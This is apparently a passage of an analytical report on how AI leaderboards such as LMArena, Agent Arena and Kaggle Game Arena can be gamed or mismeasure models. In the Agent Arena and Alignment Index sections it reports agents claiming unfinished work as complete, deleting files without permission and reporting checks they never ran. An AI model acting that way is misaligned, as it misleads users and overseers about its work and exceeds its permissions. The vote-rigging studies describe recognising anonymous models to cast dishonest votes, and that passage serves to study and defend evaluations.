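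Some prompts in a test with live users repeat from month to month, although more than nine in ten did not recur from December to January. LMArena also filters out the most frequent prompts before calculating ratings, which reduces the benefit of preparing for them. A developer gains more from learning what kinds of questions people ask and what kinds of answers win than from preparing for particular prompts. If the resulting model is better only at Arena-style chats, this is task-type overfitting.

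#### The fine-tuning experiment

Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same amount of time to measure how much Arena data could help. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples, and the rest came from Cohere's usual mix of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. GPT-4o then judged each copy's answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users.

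| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26 points, more than doubling, which is the paper's headline gain of 112%. Sampling error can't explain a rise that large on 500 prompts. LMArena answers that ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by a machine judge, not by human votes, so the experiment doesn't show a gain on Arena itself.

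That objection is correct, but the result is still relevant. Arena's team published ArenaHard, and ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. However, that correlation was measured on existing models, and training on Arena data could raise scores from a machine judge more than scores from people, for instance by changing the style of answers. If people had voted exactly as GPT-4o did, the gain would have been about 200 rating points. That figure is best read as a result for this judge rather than a forecast for Arena. The researchers had already entered private models on the site, so they could have tested the three copies there with human voters.

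The MMLU scores are weaker evidence of overfitting than the paper suggests, because there is little reason to expect practice with chats to improve results on a multiple-choice exam. The flat scores show that the gain did not extend to exam knowledge, but the model may still have become better at helping people in other kinds of conversation. Checking this would have required testing the model on chats from a different group of users.

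The experiment also can't show that any company did this. Singh and colleagues think it likely because a high rank is so valuable, but they have no direct evidence of how OpenAI, Google or Meta used the conversations. They expect their estimate to be too low, because large companies have more data and would tune the training more carefully.

### Models that stop playing

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. They call these 205 models "silently deprecated". The group includes 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. In its reply, LMArena did not contest these numbers, and it promised to mark retired models clearly.

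The site has to remove old models because it has a limited number of votes and users want to try new models. But removal can distort the ratings, because users' questions change after a model leaves. English prompts fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025, and Russian prompts rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A model that is good at Russian but was removed early would never get credit for it, and its old results would still affect the ratings of its former opponents.

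The researchers illustrated this by simulating four models and two types of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on one type but only 20% of the time on the other. When D left halfway through, just before the second type became common, the final ranking changed completely. Such a sharp reversal is probably rare on Arena, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how large it is there.

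A second simulation limited which models could be paired. With too few links between groups, the Bradley–Terry ratings put four of seven models in the wrong order. The researchers warn that removing many models could have the same effect on Arena, but they do not show that Arena's network of battles had split. New models are mostly paired with other current models, so the ratings near the top should be reasonably well connected. Comparisons between a current model and one removed two years ago are less reliable.

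### Arena's rules in late 2026

Arena has tightened some of its rules since the dispute. In May 2025 it began to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once, and the mark stayed until the model had received 2,000 new votes after its public release. A developer that tested ten versions could still publish a lucky score without any warning. Since September 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena has put a "preliminary" mark on every model that was tested anonymously before its release.

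The mark stays until the model has "enough fresh votes", but Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its policy as of late October 2026, no longer gives a number. It also doesn't specify whether the earlier votes still count afterwards. Arena could exclude them without much difficulty, since in July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four of its leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Counting only votes cast after release for every model would remove the luck from private testing, but developers would still benefit from having chosen the version voters prefer.

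Developers may still test as many versions as Arena has room for. Each version gets its own code name and collects at least 1,000 votes unless the developer withdraws it first. Arena gives the developer the results privately, then removes the version from the site. Developers can't stop tests of public models, so they can hide bad results only for unreleased ones. At least 20% of battles must be between public models, so unreleased models can take part in up to 80%.

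A developer that wants a leaderboard score before its model is public elsewhere must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must also make the model available worldwide within two weeks and provide access for at least 30 days. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the released version differs. An earlier version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), already had most of these conditions in April.

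The rules on data have become less specific. In 2025 LMArena offered developers up to 20% of the votes on their unreleased models and promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from July of that year. In its current policy, Arena says only that it shares conversation data with developers when it tests their unreleased models and that it releases "a fraction" of its data to the public. Arena has published its ranking software and keeps a public list of retired models, but outsiders need the complete votes to reproduce the ratings.

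Next to each model's rank, Arena also shows a "rank spread", the range of places the model could hold given the margins of error. This helps readers ignore small gaps, but the margins are based on one model's votes and don't account for how many of the developer's other privately tested variants it outscored before being listed.

Singh and colleagues had recommended limiting developers to, for example, three private versions at a time and permanently publishing every version's score. Willison asked for a note beside the top model stating how many versions its developer had tested and how they scored. Arena requires neither. Yang and Chen (2026) show in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that readers who know only the number of versions cannot tell how far to discount a lead. They took Meta's 27 versions as a reference and calculated how large a lead must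 be before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Versions of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same questions of a fixed test, so 27 of them can offer as few chances of a lucky score as five independent models or as many as 19. On Arena, each version gets its own prompts and voters, so 27 versions probably offer nearly 27 independent chances.

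## Swaying or forging the votes

Testing many private versions and releasing the favourite works only because voters' tastes change more slowly than their prompts. Arena's users write new questions every day, but if they liked long, neatly formatted answers last month, they will probably like them next month too. A developer can train for such tastes without seeing the future questions.

Arena has demonstrated this with image generators, which its researchers trained on 5 million past votes, combined with rewards for meeting explicit criteria. Arena (2026) reports that one, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on the live leaderboard. Being liked is much of what makes a picture good, so this is not necessarily gaming. Training on votes is a bigger problem for answers about tax law, which voters can like even when the answers are wrong.

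The investment-research firm Sacra notes in *Arena incentives degrade ecological validity* that Arena has released large sets of conversations with votes and run a public contest to predict which answer people would prefer. Sacra argues that the data and the contest help developers learn both the scoring rule and what users need.

Voters also respond to substance. In November 2026, Arena described an experiment in which AI agents tested generated applications by using them. Training a model only on the results of these tests raised its score by 50 Arena points, enough to win about 57% of battles against the version without this training.

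### Style control

In August 2024 the site's operators introduced style control to separate the content of an answer from its presentation. It adds the differences in style between two answers to the Bradley–Terry model as extra terms:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + β₁ × (difference in length) + β₂ × (difference in headings) + β₃ × (difference in bold text) + β₄ × (difference in lists).

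A program estimates the strengths, here on a logarithmic scale, together with the four β values. If models win more often when they write the longer answer, the length term accounts for that advantage, so the ratings exclude it. Arena uses the same technique to remove the advantage of the answer shown on the left.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a β of about 0.25 per standard deviation. If two models were equally strong, the one whose answer was one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time, equivalent to 43 rating points. Headings, bold text and lists added only about 3 to 5 points each. With style control on, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. These models are long out of date, and the effects may have changed. They also vary with the task. In August 2025 Arena noticed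 that style had different effects in web search than in ordinary chat, and made the plain Bradley–Terry ratings the default for its search leaderboard while it studied those effects.

The correction can be too large because longer answers are often better. Suppose a longer answer wins because it includes a warning that the shorter one left out. The formula can't distinguish the warning from padding, so it may attribute some of the win to length. An experiment could isolate the effect of length by showing voters two versions of the same answer, one padded with empty sentences.

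A more serious limitation is that the formula corrects only for the features it counts, which don't include flattery or a confident tone. If a model gains 20 points by complimenting users on their questions, those points stay in its rating. Style control may make such tricks more attractive to developers, who gain less from padding answers once the formula corrects for length.

Confidence is especially hard to correct for because it is often justified. A voter who doesn't know the answer can't easily tell a confident right answer from a confident wrong one. Since July 2026, Arena has published a leaderboard that takes account of factual accuracy as well as votes. This deals with the problem more directly than another style term would, but it requires a reliable way to check facts.

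### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's release of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 showed how much a model's rank can depend on tuning for voters. Meta's announcement cited an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which ranked second. The downloadable model was a different version, and it ranked 32nd when LMArena added it to the leaderboard.

Meta said that it experiments with many custom variants, and that this one was optimised for chat and also did well on the site. LMArena responded that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised to appeal to voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could judge the answers, and promised to update its policies.

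The prompts were new and the votes were real, so the score may have fairly measured how much voters liked the experimental version, but it was misleading about the model people could download. Arena now requires the tested and released models to be identical, which prevents a repeat of the Maverick case. A developer can still tune a model to please voters, as long as it releases that same model.

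### Recognising an anonymous model

People can also manipulate the ranking by casting dishonest votes. Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so someone who wants to promote a model first has to recognise its answers.

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested whether this anonymity holds. They collected answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers on the words in those answers. With suitable prompts, the classifiers could tell most target models from the others more than 95% of the time. Asking a model who it was also identified it over 90% of the time, but the site already discarded votes from conversations that mentioned a model's name.

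The researchers then simulated an attacker who could recognise the target with 95% accuracy and voted only when it seemed to be in the battle. Most battles don't include the target, so the attacker had to submit far more prompts than votes.

| Target model | Change in rank | Dishonest votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4th to 5th | 163 | 10,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
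| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to manipulate the ranking with far fewer prompts. The Bradley–Terry model fits all the ratings together, so a vote in one battle can affect models that were not in it. An attacker can therefore use every battle to promote a target model. For example, if the target ranks just behind a rival, a vote against the rival in any battle can help the target overtake it.

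In a simulation based on 1.7 million past votes, Min and colleagues could improve a model's rank with hundreds of dishonest votes. In one demonstration, Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model, rose 15 places, whereas about 27,000 ordinary votes moved it up only one. The two studies count votes differently. Min and colleagues count every battle the attacker takes part in, so their hundreds of votes should be compared with the tens of thousands of prompts in the table.

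Their main demonstrations used small models such as Vicuna-7B, which ranked well below the top of the leaderboard. A gain of a few points can move a model up several places where many models have similar ratings, so these results don't show that reaching first place would be as easy.

### Defences against vote rigging

Both teams warned the site's operators in 2024 and ran their attacks only in simulation. The site already had bot protection, limits on how often a user could vote, and checks for malicious users. Huang and colleagues worked with the operators on further defences, including logins and tests to tell people from bots, and estimated that these would make an attack substantially more expensive. Daily vote limits work well against an attacker who needs tens of thousands of prompts, but less well against one who needs hundreds. Min and colleagues tested several defences and concluded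 that the site needed stronger ones.

The operators of the real leaderboard state in a note in Huang and colleagues' paper that they knew of no attempt to manipulate it. This is reassuring about crude attacks but less so about careful ones, because a patient attacker with many accounts would try to look like ordinary voters.

Arena has since improved its filters. In July 2025 it tightened its limit on how often the most common prompts can count, which removes around 10% of votes. It also improved its detection of prompts meant to reveal a model's identity, which affects fewer than 4% of votes. In September it started removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. Most of the filtered votes were probably harmless, because many people type the same greeting or ask a chatbot its name out of curiosity.

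When Arena applied its filters more consistently in January 2026, the rankings hardly changed. That could mean there was little manipulation, or that the filters missed it. Arena's changelog, which runs to late October 2026, mentions no confirmed attack.

False votes also have more effect when a model has few honest ones. Suppose a model has won half of its 1,000 battles, and an attacker adds 50 false wins. Its win rate rises to 52.4%, which raises its score by about 17 points. With 20,000 honest votes, the same 50 false wins would add less than one point. New models are therefore the easiest to manipulate, when their developers are announcing their ranks. Arena's margins of error don't account for dishonest votes.

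### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

Arena is now a large business. In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, which gives AI developers and other companies detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. Annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, up from $30 million in December, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion.

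Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* describes a conflict of interest in which the companies whose models Arena ranks in public also pay it for private tests. Arena has run more than 300 tests of unreleased models. Sacra warns that even the appearance of favouritism could harm Arena, because its business depends on trust in the leaderboard. This gives Arena a strong reason not to sell places on it. Sacra describes no case in which a payment changed a ranking.

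A paying customer could still influence Arena in less obvious ways. Arena decides how many private versions a developer may test, which votes to discard and what counts as success. The Next Web reports that customers pay for what they use, so the revenue is not recurring. A large developer that disliked a rule could quickly cut its spending, so Arena has some reason to keep its biggest customers happy.

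The service can also encourage gaming even when the ranking is honest. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said the company competes "for the same dollar" as businesses that supply human feedback for training models. A developer that pays to learn why voters preferred a rival's answers can use that knowledge to make its next model more helpful or just more appealing. Arena therefore earns money by helping developers do better on a test it runs. The customers with the largest budgets can learn the most, although published votes give smaller developers some of the same information.

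Arena argues that live use makes its tests trustworthy. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's funding, quotes its announcement that fixed benchmarks stop working once models can detect that they are being tested. Arena presents itself as the neutral third party that can check how AI behaves in real use. A model is less likely to detect a test when the task comes from someone who actually wants it done.

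But a developer can still study the kinds of tasks users bring and how they react, so live use doesn't prevent overfitting to those kinds of tasks.

### From votes to agent sessions

In June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, a leaderboard for agents that work on users' own jobs, such as writing code or researching a topic. In one week, users gave the agents 160,480 tasks. Arena assigns a model to each session at random and measures how the session goes, so users no longer compare two answers.

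Random assignment prevents a bias that would arise if users picked the model themselves and gave their hardest jobs to the one they thought strongest. Arena then calculates each model's effect on an outcome:

effect of a model = average outcome with that model − average outcome across an even mix of all models.

If three models succeed on 70%, 60% and 50% of tasks, their effects are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. If a fourth model is added and succeeds on 80%, the average rises to 65% and the first model's effect falls to +5, although its performance hasn't changed. These scores can therefore rank models at a given time but can't by themselves measure progress.

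Arena started with five outcomes and averaged the results:

- whether the user marks the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaints
- whether the user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it
- how quickly the agent recovers from a failed command
- whether the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist

The first three outcomes still depend on the user's reaction, so a charming agent might score better than an equally competent but blunt one. Users may also approve work they haven't checked. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". If a user believes the agent and presses the approve button, the first outcome counts the bluff as a success.

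The other two outcomes come from the agent's actions, but they can also be poor measures. The recovery score originally gave no credit to an agent that made no errors, and it counted any successful command after a failure as a recovery, even an unrelated one. In October 2026 Arena replaced it with the number of failures per command, as judged by a language model. An agent could still improve that score by running many easy, unnecessary commands. The score for responding to corrections had a similar fault, because agents that made more mistakes had more chances to fix them. Arena changed it in September to reward agents for getting things right the first time.

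Using a language model as the judge also makes the results depend on taste again. In September 2026, Arena reported that such judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Deciding whether a command failed depends less on taste than comparing two essays does, but a judge could still be more lenient towards models like itself.

Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) shows how much a model's rank depends on which outcomes are counted. On 22 November it covered 69 models and more than a million sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487 points, 107 more than Claude Opus 5.5 in second place. On task completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 1,346 points, followed by Fable at 1,338 and Opus at 1,334. Most of Fable's overall lead seems to come from the index's other outcomes, which are praise, response to corrections and reliable use of commands. These may be good reasons to prefer Fable,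 but the three models are nearly equal for a buyer who cares only about finished work.

### The Alignment Index

In October 2026 Arena added the Alignment Index, which measures whether agents behave as their users would want. It compares 27 models over 90,000 sessions, checking for unauthorised actions, misattributed statements or facts, and false claims to have finished a task. Arena reports that newer generations do better, but that even leading models delete files without permission or report checks they never ran. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models.

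The index can catch failures that win votes. An agent that confidently announces success may please a user who doesn't look closely, but the session record can show that it never ran the test it mentioned. To do well on the index, a developer has to make its agent more honest or make the agent's dishonesty harder to detect. No one can tell from a higher score which of these happened without also checking a sample of the sessions that appear clean.

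Rare failures also make it hard to tell the leading models apart. If the sessions were divided evenly, each model would have about 3,300. For failures that occur in about 1% of sessions, the margin of error on the difference between two models would be about half a percentage point. An agent that deceives its user in 1.0% of sessions could not be reliably distinguished from one that does so in 1.4%, which is 40% more often.

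## Head-to-head games and rating ladders

A game can compare two models without a human judge. In chess, for example, a program can confirm checkmate, and a flattering or neatly formatted answer doesn't affect the result. Games also seem to stay challenging, because improving players set each other harder problems.

Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Game Arena* for Kaggle Game Arena, a Google platform where language models play each other. In the abstract of their September 2026 report, they write that play gets stronger as models evolve, "preventing performance saturation". In the body, they more cautiously call games "less subject to saturation".

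### How Kaggle Game Arena works

The researchers tested 11 of the strongest models available in February 2026, from five developers. Newer models have since surpassed most of them, so the results are now more useful for judging the method than for choosing a model.

In every game, a model reads a description of the current position and the game's history, then replies with one action. The harness, which is the software around a model in a test, sends the text, checks the reply and allows retries. Game Arena uses the same harness for every model in a game.

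In chess, each pair of models plays 40 games, 20 with each colour. The harness doesn't list the legal moves. A model that proposes an illegal move gets three more tries and loses the game if they all fail. The researchers fit Bradley–Terry ratings to the results, as Arena does with votes, and count a draw as half a win.

In poker, each pair of models plays 20,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers prepare 10,000 deals and use each one twice, swapping the models' seats and cards the second time. Suppose one model wins 20 chips with a strong hand, and its opponent wins 12 with the same hand after the swap. Both were dealt the same cards, so the 8-chip difference reflects how they played. The models play in batches of 100 hands and can read the batch's full history, including the opponent's private cards from earlier hands, which helps them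 adapt. The score is the number of big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) won per 100 hands.

Werewolf has eight players with secret roles. Two werewolves, who know each other, remove a player each night, and the villagers try to identify the werewolves and vote them out during the day. One villager can investigate a player each night, and another can protect one. The results cover about 31,500 games. The rating method separates a model's skill from the advantages of the roles it happened to get.

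| Model | Chess rating | Poker, big blinds per 100 hands | Werewolf place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | −15.2 | 1st |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | +5.5 | 2nd |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 | 3rd |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 | 7th |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | −19.2 | 6th |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | 8th |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 | 4th |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 | 5th |
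| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10.1 | – |

Google's models led in two of the three games on Google's own platform. The company has published the harness and the full game records, so outsiders can check the results.

### Can a game saturate?

A relative rating has no maximum, since a new model can always beat the current leader. But it shows only how models compare with each other. The researchers set the lowest-rated chess model, DeepSeek V3.2, to zero, so Gemini 3 Pro's rating of 1325 means it is 1325 points above DeepSeek. If every model improved by 300 points, the table would stay the same.

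To measure progress, testers need opponents whose strength doesn't change. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also match the models against Stockfish, a chess program, at several fixed skill levels, which gives an approximate rating on an outside scale. They warn that the rating is less reliable for models weaker or stronger than those levels. Keeping old models in the pool would also help, but developers retire them.

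A rating without a maximum can still stop separating the best players. Two people who play noughts and crosses perfectly always draw, and very strong chess players often draw. If two models draw 90% of their games, and the better one wins 7% and loses 3%, it scores 52%, a lead of about 14 rating points. Testers would need roughly 240 games to be confident that the lead was real. With 40 games per pair, they would usually see no reliable difference.

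The leaders in the Game Arena chess table are already hard to separate. Gemini 3 Pro is rated 28 points above Gemini 3 Flash, but the published margins of error are around 100 points either way. With a 28-point lead, Pro should score about 54% against Flash, and confirming that lead from their direct games would take about 600 games if none were drawn.

Poker scores can also stop distinguishing the top models. In two-player poker, a perfectly balanced strategy at least breaks even on average against any opponent. If every leading model learned to play close to that strategy, all their scores would approach zero, and luck would hide the small differences that remained. Even after 180,000 hands per model, GPT-5.2's margin of error is about 7 big blinds per 100 hands. With margins like that, testers would need about 25 times as many hands, or 4.4 million per model, to tell apart two models that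 differed by only 2 big blinds per 100.

Werewolf had a different weakness, in that its standard rules gave the villagers a simple strategy. The villager who can investigate players could announce the role immediately, and the one who can protect players could then guard the investigator every night. With Gemini 3 Pro playing all eight roles, the villagers won 73.4% of games. The researchers changed the rules on protection, voting order and ties, which cut the villagers' win rate to 56.7%. Even a game built on open-ended conversation can evidently have a simple winning strategy, and someone has to notice it and change the rules.

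So it is reasonable to expect games to stay useful as tests for longer than a fixed list of questions, but they may stop distinguishing the top models even if opponents keep improving.

### How the pool of opponents changes a rating

Ratings also depend on which opponents are in the pool. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 75% of the time. If each plays the others equally often, all three win 50% of their games.

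Adding an exact copy of C, which wins half its games against the original, changes A's and B's averages even though their skill stays the same. B now faces A once and a version of C twice, so its average rises to (25 + 75 + 75) / 3 = 58%, while A's falls to (75 + 25 + 25) / 3 = 42%. Bradley–Terry ratings fitted to these results would put B about 88 points above A and predict that B wins 62% of their games, although A actually wins 75% of them.

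The same thing can happen by accident if a developer enters several similar models, or on purpose if it enters copies of a model that its main product beats. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) warned in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that copies can inflate ratings this way. They also gave a real example of a cycle among Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version 70% of the time, the second version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Ordinary ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

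Their remedy, Nash averaging, can be pictured as a contest between two captains who each choose a mix of players. For every game, one player is drawn at random from each mix. The method finds a mix that no other mix can beat on average, and rates each player by its results against that mix. A player's weight is its share of this mix. A, B and C each have a weight of one third. When a copy of C joins, C and the copy get one sixth each, so A and B still have equal ratings.

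Under Nash averaging, a small change in results can change ratings sharply. Suppose player 1 beats player 2 in 82% of games, player 2 beats player 3 in 82%, and players 1 and 3 are almost equal. If player 3 has a tiny edge over player 1, the three form a cycle and get equal ratings. If player 1 has the edge, it gets all the weight, and player 2 drops by about 260 points on the usual scale. A few games between players 1 and 3 could therefore decide player 2's rating. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the weights can jump like this. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that the method may judge agents on just a few tasks and that, because it ignores copies of tasks, it offers no way to give important tasks more weight.

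Later work extends ratings that copies don't affect to games with more than two players or without a strict winner and loser. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) proposes one method, and Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, propose another, which Game Arena adapted for Werewolf. In simulations, Liu and colleagues found that developers who chase ordinary ratings concentrate on the skills that the test's prompts cover most. They also warn that copies can affect the usual way of choosing among several solutions, which is to pick the one that spreads the weights most evenly. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe choosing the most even solution for Werewolf, so copies may affect their ratings too.

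How much this matters depends on how common cycles are. Game Arena's full Werewolf results contain none, but random samples of 1,000 games contained about two each, so cycles in small tournaments may often be noise.

In poker, the pool of opponents can affect the rankings even without cycles. Winnings add up to zero, so the other nine models' average profit of 10.5 big blinds per 100 hands came entirely from GPT-5 mini's losses. Grok 4 finished third overall but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, and it won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini. Its third place reflects a real skill, beating weak players by a lot, but it might well have finished lower in a pool without GPT-5 mini.

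### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

A top player can also have a serious weakness that its rating doesn't reflect, if nobody in the pool exploits it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human. They trained another program, called an adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. When choosing a move, the adversary could check how KataGo would respond to any position.

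The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, that is, without looking ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The researchers blocked that trick and trained another adversary, which gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group. The adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million positions per move, the adversary won 72% against a version of KataGo without the fix for early passing. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

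The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, so no single rating per player can describe these results. The adversary also beat other superhuman Go programs that it had not trained against, and human experts learned to win unaided with the same trick.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the ring attack to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. The updated program defended well against the original adversary, but newly trained adversaries beat it in other ways. The researchers then trained a Go program and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, much like the rounds of adversarial question-writing behind Dynabench.

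| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Positions the Go program examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Attack positions added to training, December 2023 | 91% | 512 |
| More attack positions, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds, with a different adversary | 42% | 65,536 |

The adversary that won 91% of its games used a new trick that got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. Training it took 6% as much compute as training its opponent. For the adversary that won 81%, the figure was less than 5%. For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues built a professional-level Go program with a different type of neural network, but it also lost to ring attacks.

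The defences did help, since adversaries won less often against defended programs that searched deeply. But a program that loses 42% of its games to a player this weak could still lose its place at the top of a ladder. A developer could use the same method to defeat a rival's model if it can query that model freely. These experiments used specialised Go programs, so they don't show how common such attacks would be against language models or how much they would cost.

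### CodeClash and its human-written opponents

Language models can also compete through programs they write. In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) ran tournaments in six programming games, including poker, a tank battle and Core War, in which programs share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. In each of a tournament's 15 rounds, a model has up to 30 turns to edit its program before the programs play. The model can read the records of earlier rounds but not its opponent's code. Eight models took part, and each pair played ten tournaments in every game, for a total of 25,200 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with a rating of 1389, ahead of GPT-5 at 1360 and o3 at 1343.

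Yang and colleagues then tested some of the models against a ladder of fixed programs written by people, ordered from weakest to strongest. A model moved up a rung when it beat the current program, and its score was the highest rung it passed in the best of five runs. For two of the games, these results can be compared with the ratings from matches between models.

| Model | Core War rating against models | Core War rung, of 264 | RobotRumble rating against models | RobotRumble rung, of 58 |
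|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1641 | 205 | 1423 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 1199 | 201 | 1293 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1043 | 233 | 1044 | 54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 926 | 260 | 1092 | 57 |

For these four models, the two rankings are close to reversed, although Yang and colleagues call them "broadly consistent". GPT-5 mini had the lowest Core War rating of all eight models but climbed the furthest against human programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rating in both games but did poorly on both ladders.

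Some of this may come from how the ladder works. A model stops climbing when it meets one opponent it plays badly against, and taking the best of five runs favours a model with erratic results. Four models are also too few to establish a general pattern. Still, in this case a high rating against other models did not predict success against outside opponents.

Adding players to Core War made the results much less stable. The winner changed from one round to the next 18.2% of the time with two players and 48.4% of the time with six. The overall winner's average share of the points fell from 78.0% to 28.6%. The order of the models stayed similar over 20 tournaments, but a single six-player tournament would be a poor guide to which model is best.

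### Preparing for a particular opponent

A developer that knows which opponent its model will face can prepare for that opponent instead of improving the model's general play. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite programs for the game Core War, keeping versions that did well against a chosen opponent. Between them, the resulting specialists beat or drew with 283 of 294 human-written programs, but any single specialist beat only about 28% of them. A developer that could pick a specialist for each match would therefore rarely lose, even without a good general program.

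When the researchers required each new program to beat all its predecessors, the programs became better against human-written opponents they had not trained on. A large and varied pool of opponents therefore makes narrow preparation less effective. The result is also a reason to hide some opponents from developers, as testers do with held-out questions.

Seeing an opponent's code did not always help the models in CodeClash. In a Core War experiment with three models, Yang and colleagues showed each player its opponent's program from the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked at it in 99.3% of rounds and won slightly fewer rounds than before. GPT-5 looked in only 12.8% of rounds, yet its win rate rose by 7.8 points to 74.6%. These 2025 models were apparently not good at finding weaknesses in code within 30 turns. The attacks on KataGo suggest that a developer preparing for weeks could do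 much better.

Choosing opponents is another way to raise a rating in games with cycles. In the example with A, B and C, B wins 50% of its games if it plays everyone equally, but 75% if it plays only C. Game Arena avoids this by giving every pair the same number of games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues want to replace this rule with a scheduler that gives more games to closely matched pairs. That would save money, but when results form a cycle, the schedule affects the ratings, so the scheduler would have to correct for this.

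#### Memorised openings

Language models are trained on millions of published chess games, so they may have memorised opening moves. In Game Arena's ordinary chess test, the models all favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which each game began from one of 20 popular positions, reached after one move by each side. The ranking of the 11 models stayed the same except that the two Gemini models at the top swapped places.

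This is fairly good evidence that knowing one favourite opening did not decide the ranking. Stockfish's analysis also supports this, since the models were about level in the opening and the gaps between them widened in the middle of the game. But models are likely to know popular positions, so broader memorisation may still have given some of them an advantage. Starting from unusual positions would be a stricter check.

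#### Harnesses that prevent illegal moves

A chess rating can depend as much on the harness as on the model's strategy. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoHarness* that illegal moves accounted for 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in an earlier Game Arena chess competition. They had the same model write code to check its own moves and revise it over several rounds of feedback from the game. The code prevented every illegal move in 145 text-based games and let Gemini 2.5 Flash outperform the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

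Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the score is for. Tracking the pieces is part of playing chess, so a test without a list of legal moves is legitimate. But the rating would mislead someone who reads it as a measure of planning, because a model that plans well but occasionally tries to move a pinned piece illegally can lose to a worse planner. In the February 2026 chess results, the weakest models often needed more than ten retries per game, while the best Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2.

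Lou and colleagues also had Gemini write a complete program that chose every move without calling a language model. On 16 one-player games, this program scored higher on average than GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. The result measures Gemini's ability to write a game-playing program rather than its ability to play.

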